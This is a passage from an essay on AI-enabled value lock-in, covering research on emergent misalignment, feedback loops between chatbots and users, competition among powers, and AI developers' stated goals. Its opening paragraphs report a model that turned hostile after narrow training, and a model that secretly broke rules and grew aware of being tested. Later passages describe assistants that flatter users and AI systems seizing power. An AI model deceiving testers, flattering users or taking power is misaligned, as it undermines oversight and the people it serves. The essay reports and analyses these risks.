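The second step of the lock-in argument requires AI that does what its makers intend, and experiments on recent models have shown how easily training can go wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code to teach a security class. Training on a narrow task had changed the model's broader behavior, and a permanent institution would have to prevent this kind of drift.

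Training can also reduce covert behavior in AI models, though it has not eliminated it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety testing organization, reported that they had trained the model o3 not to secretly break rules or withhold information. The rate of such behavior in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, which may account for some of the improvement.

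These models did not meet the standard that lock-in requires. That does not refute *AGI and Lock-in*, because the paper is about what a rich and patient government could eventually build. A dominant government could use slow, expensive methods and ban any AI it did not trust. Even if alignment failed, one set of values might still become permanent, because AI systems with values nobody intended might take power and keep it.

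### Feedback loops between people and chatbots

Beliefs could also become entrenched without anyone planning it, because chatbots and people learn from each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop with a group of users and one AI, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps gathering imperfect evidence and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's opinions. The users treat its answer as independent evidence even though it already includes their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

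Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's opinion and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as one's own. The group becomes stuck on a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25, and the group eventually finds the truth. If both weights are 0.2, the left side is 4, so old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence arrives, and everyone becomes certain of something false.

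The result depends on the AI adding up its users' opinions, in which case a chatbot with millions of users could easily exceed this limit. If the AI averages the opinions instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means the group gets stuck only if people trust the chatbot more than their own evidence.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics were four debates from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In all four, the simulated people converged on a view near one extreme. However, their instructions specified how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence, so the simulation shows how the loop could work rather than how real people behave.

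For evidence about real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It also turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. Something else may have changed at the same time as the models, and they call their evidence preliminary.

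According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), the complete loop, in which people's more uniform writing trains the next models, has not yet been studied, and its long-run effects are unknown. The effect on an individual may fade, since *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes only a temporary shift in people's priorities after they talk with a language model.

A personal assistant might entrench its user's old values instead of the majority's. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a "trust trap" in which a user relies more on an assistant because it fits him well, and it keeps steering him toward the preferences it learned in the past. If it also flatters him, he may never notice that its advice no longer matches his views. People with different politics may also choose different models, and *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through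 User Feedback* (2026) argues that this can make the models diverge. That would be bad for debate, but it would entrench disagreement rather than make one set of values permanent.

Value lock-in concerns the values of the powerful, so even a strong effect on ordinary users would not amount to it. The two problems would occur together if a ruler took all his advice from an assistant that had learned to agree with him.

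### Competition and decay

Perhaps no single power will ever get far enough ahead to impose its values on the rest. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one of its authors agreed that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in. One possible outcome in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is that competitors soon catch up with the first project to build AGI.

The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast AI capability grows. If capability doubles every year, a country three months ahead has a constant advantage of 19 percent. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the country eight times as capable as its rival. MacAskill expects growth to accelerate, so that a small lead could become decisive. But this assumes that the leader can keep its methods secret and that its rivals do not act in time to stop it.

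Values could become permanent even if rival powers keep competing. Rivals could sign a treaty and build AI to enforce it forever. If defense became much easier than attack, each could keep its own territory and values indefinitely, and whoever first claimed the most resources in space might never lose them. Lock-in might not require conquest. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

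The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would produce stable values or a takeover. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely and still change their values. Software does not age, but it becomes less useful as the systems around it change. *Will World Government Rot?* adds that empires decay too, and asks whether a world government would. Resetting an AI would not solve this problem, because the reset AI would be out of date. However, a stagnant world government with no rivals might survive for a long time even if it worked badly, whereas the Soviet Union's inefficiency endangered it partly because richer countries existed.

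Hanson's main worry about MacAskill's position is that a central power strong enough to protect humanity's options would be the most likely source of permanent values. MacAskill has acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", in which people must make some institutions permanent to prevent something worse from becoming permanent. Hanson would rather rely on competition. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that competition among AI firms will select cultures that are good at surviving, and he opposes laws that would tie AI to human culture. But competition selects whatever spreads, whether or not anyone thinks it is good, so it could remove the danger of a permanent dictator and still leave people with values none of them chose.

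The historical comparison also supports both sides less than it seems to. Every government that has fallen relied on human soldiers and officials, so its fall is weak evidence about a government that didn't need them. But nobody has observed an AGI institution for even ten years, and the claim that one would last for millions of years rests on reasoning alone. The planners of the malaria campaign also thought they knew enough. A plan for permanent rule would probably leave out something important, as most plans have, although an institution that could repair itself might survive the omission.

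### What may be worth making permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that some rules, such as basic human rights, may deserve to last. It also notes that societies may need some stability to keep bad values from becoming permanent. An institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) similarly argues that choosing the right institutions may matter more than imagining the best end state.

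Countries already try to make some values permanent on a smaller scale. West Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish human dignity or democracy, an understandable precaution after Hitler. The American constitution once protected an evil in a similar way, by barring any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. That protection at least had an end date, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could.

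A permanent right to vote differs from a permanent economic plan because voters can use it to undo other mistakes. But someone must still interpret the right. An AI that enforced it for a million years would have to decide who counts as a voter, and a definition that seems obvious now could exclude beings who deserve a vote. One safeguard would be to let the people living under the rule revise its interpretation but not abolish it. The courts or machines that decide whether a change amounts to abolition would still have a great deal of power.

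### What AI developers promise

The heads of the leading AI companies have set goals that would have pleased Fedorov, though there is little sign that they got the ideas from him. In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* that AI might help end disease within about a decade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, and perhaps double the human lifespan. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s.

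The Soviet party's 1961 program tried to describe a complete society, but none of these statements does. Their dates are forecasts, and people can criticize the statements without risking arrest. Medicine can also succeed partially, because a cure for one cancer is useful even if others remain. But someone must decide what counts as a disease, and eugenicists classified poverty and disobedience as diseases. Ending scarcity is an even vaguer goal, because no machine can supply everyone with goods such as a particular house by the sea.

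Amodei comes closest to describing a lasting political order. He warns against treating technological goals in religious terms or letting companies shape the world alone. But he proposes that democracies use their lead in AI to gain a durable advantage over autocracies, and hopes this might produce an "eternal 1991" in which democracies remain dominant permanently. Voters in democracies could still change their governments, but people in autocracies would have less say, at least until their own governments became democratic.

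Altman writes that society should set broad limits on AI use, but he does not explain how. In practice, companies make most of these decisions. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, under which they should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Anthropic expects to revise the document and so far decides on the revisions itself. People can refuse a new drug or cancel a subscription, but they cannot vote on whether to build AGI. The public can overrule the companies through legislatures and courts, as long as those institutions do not come to depend on the companies' systems to do their work.
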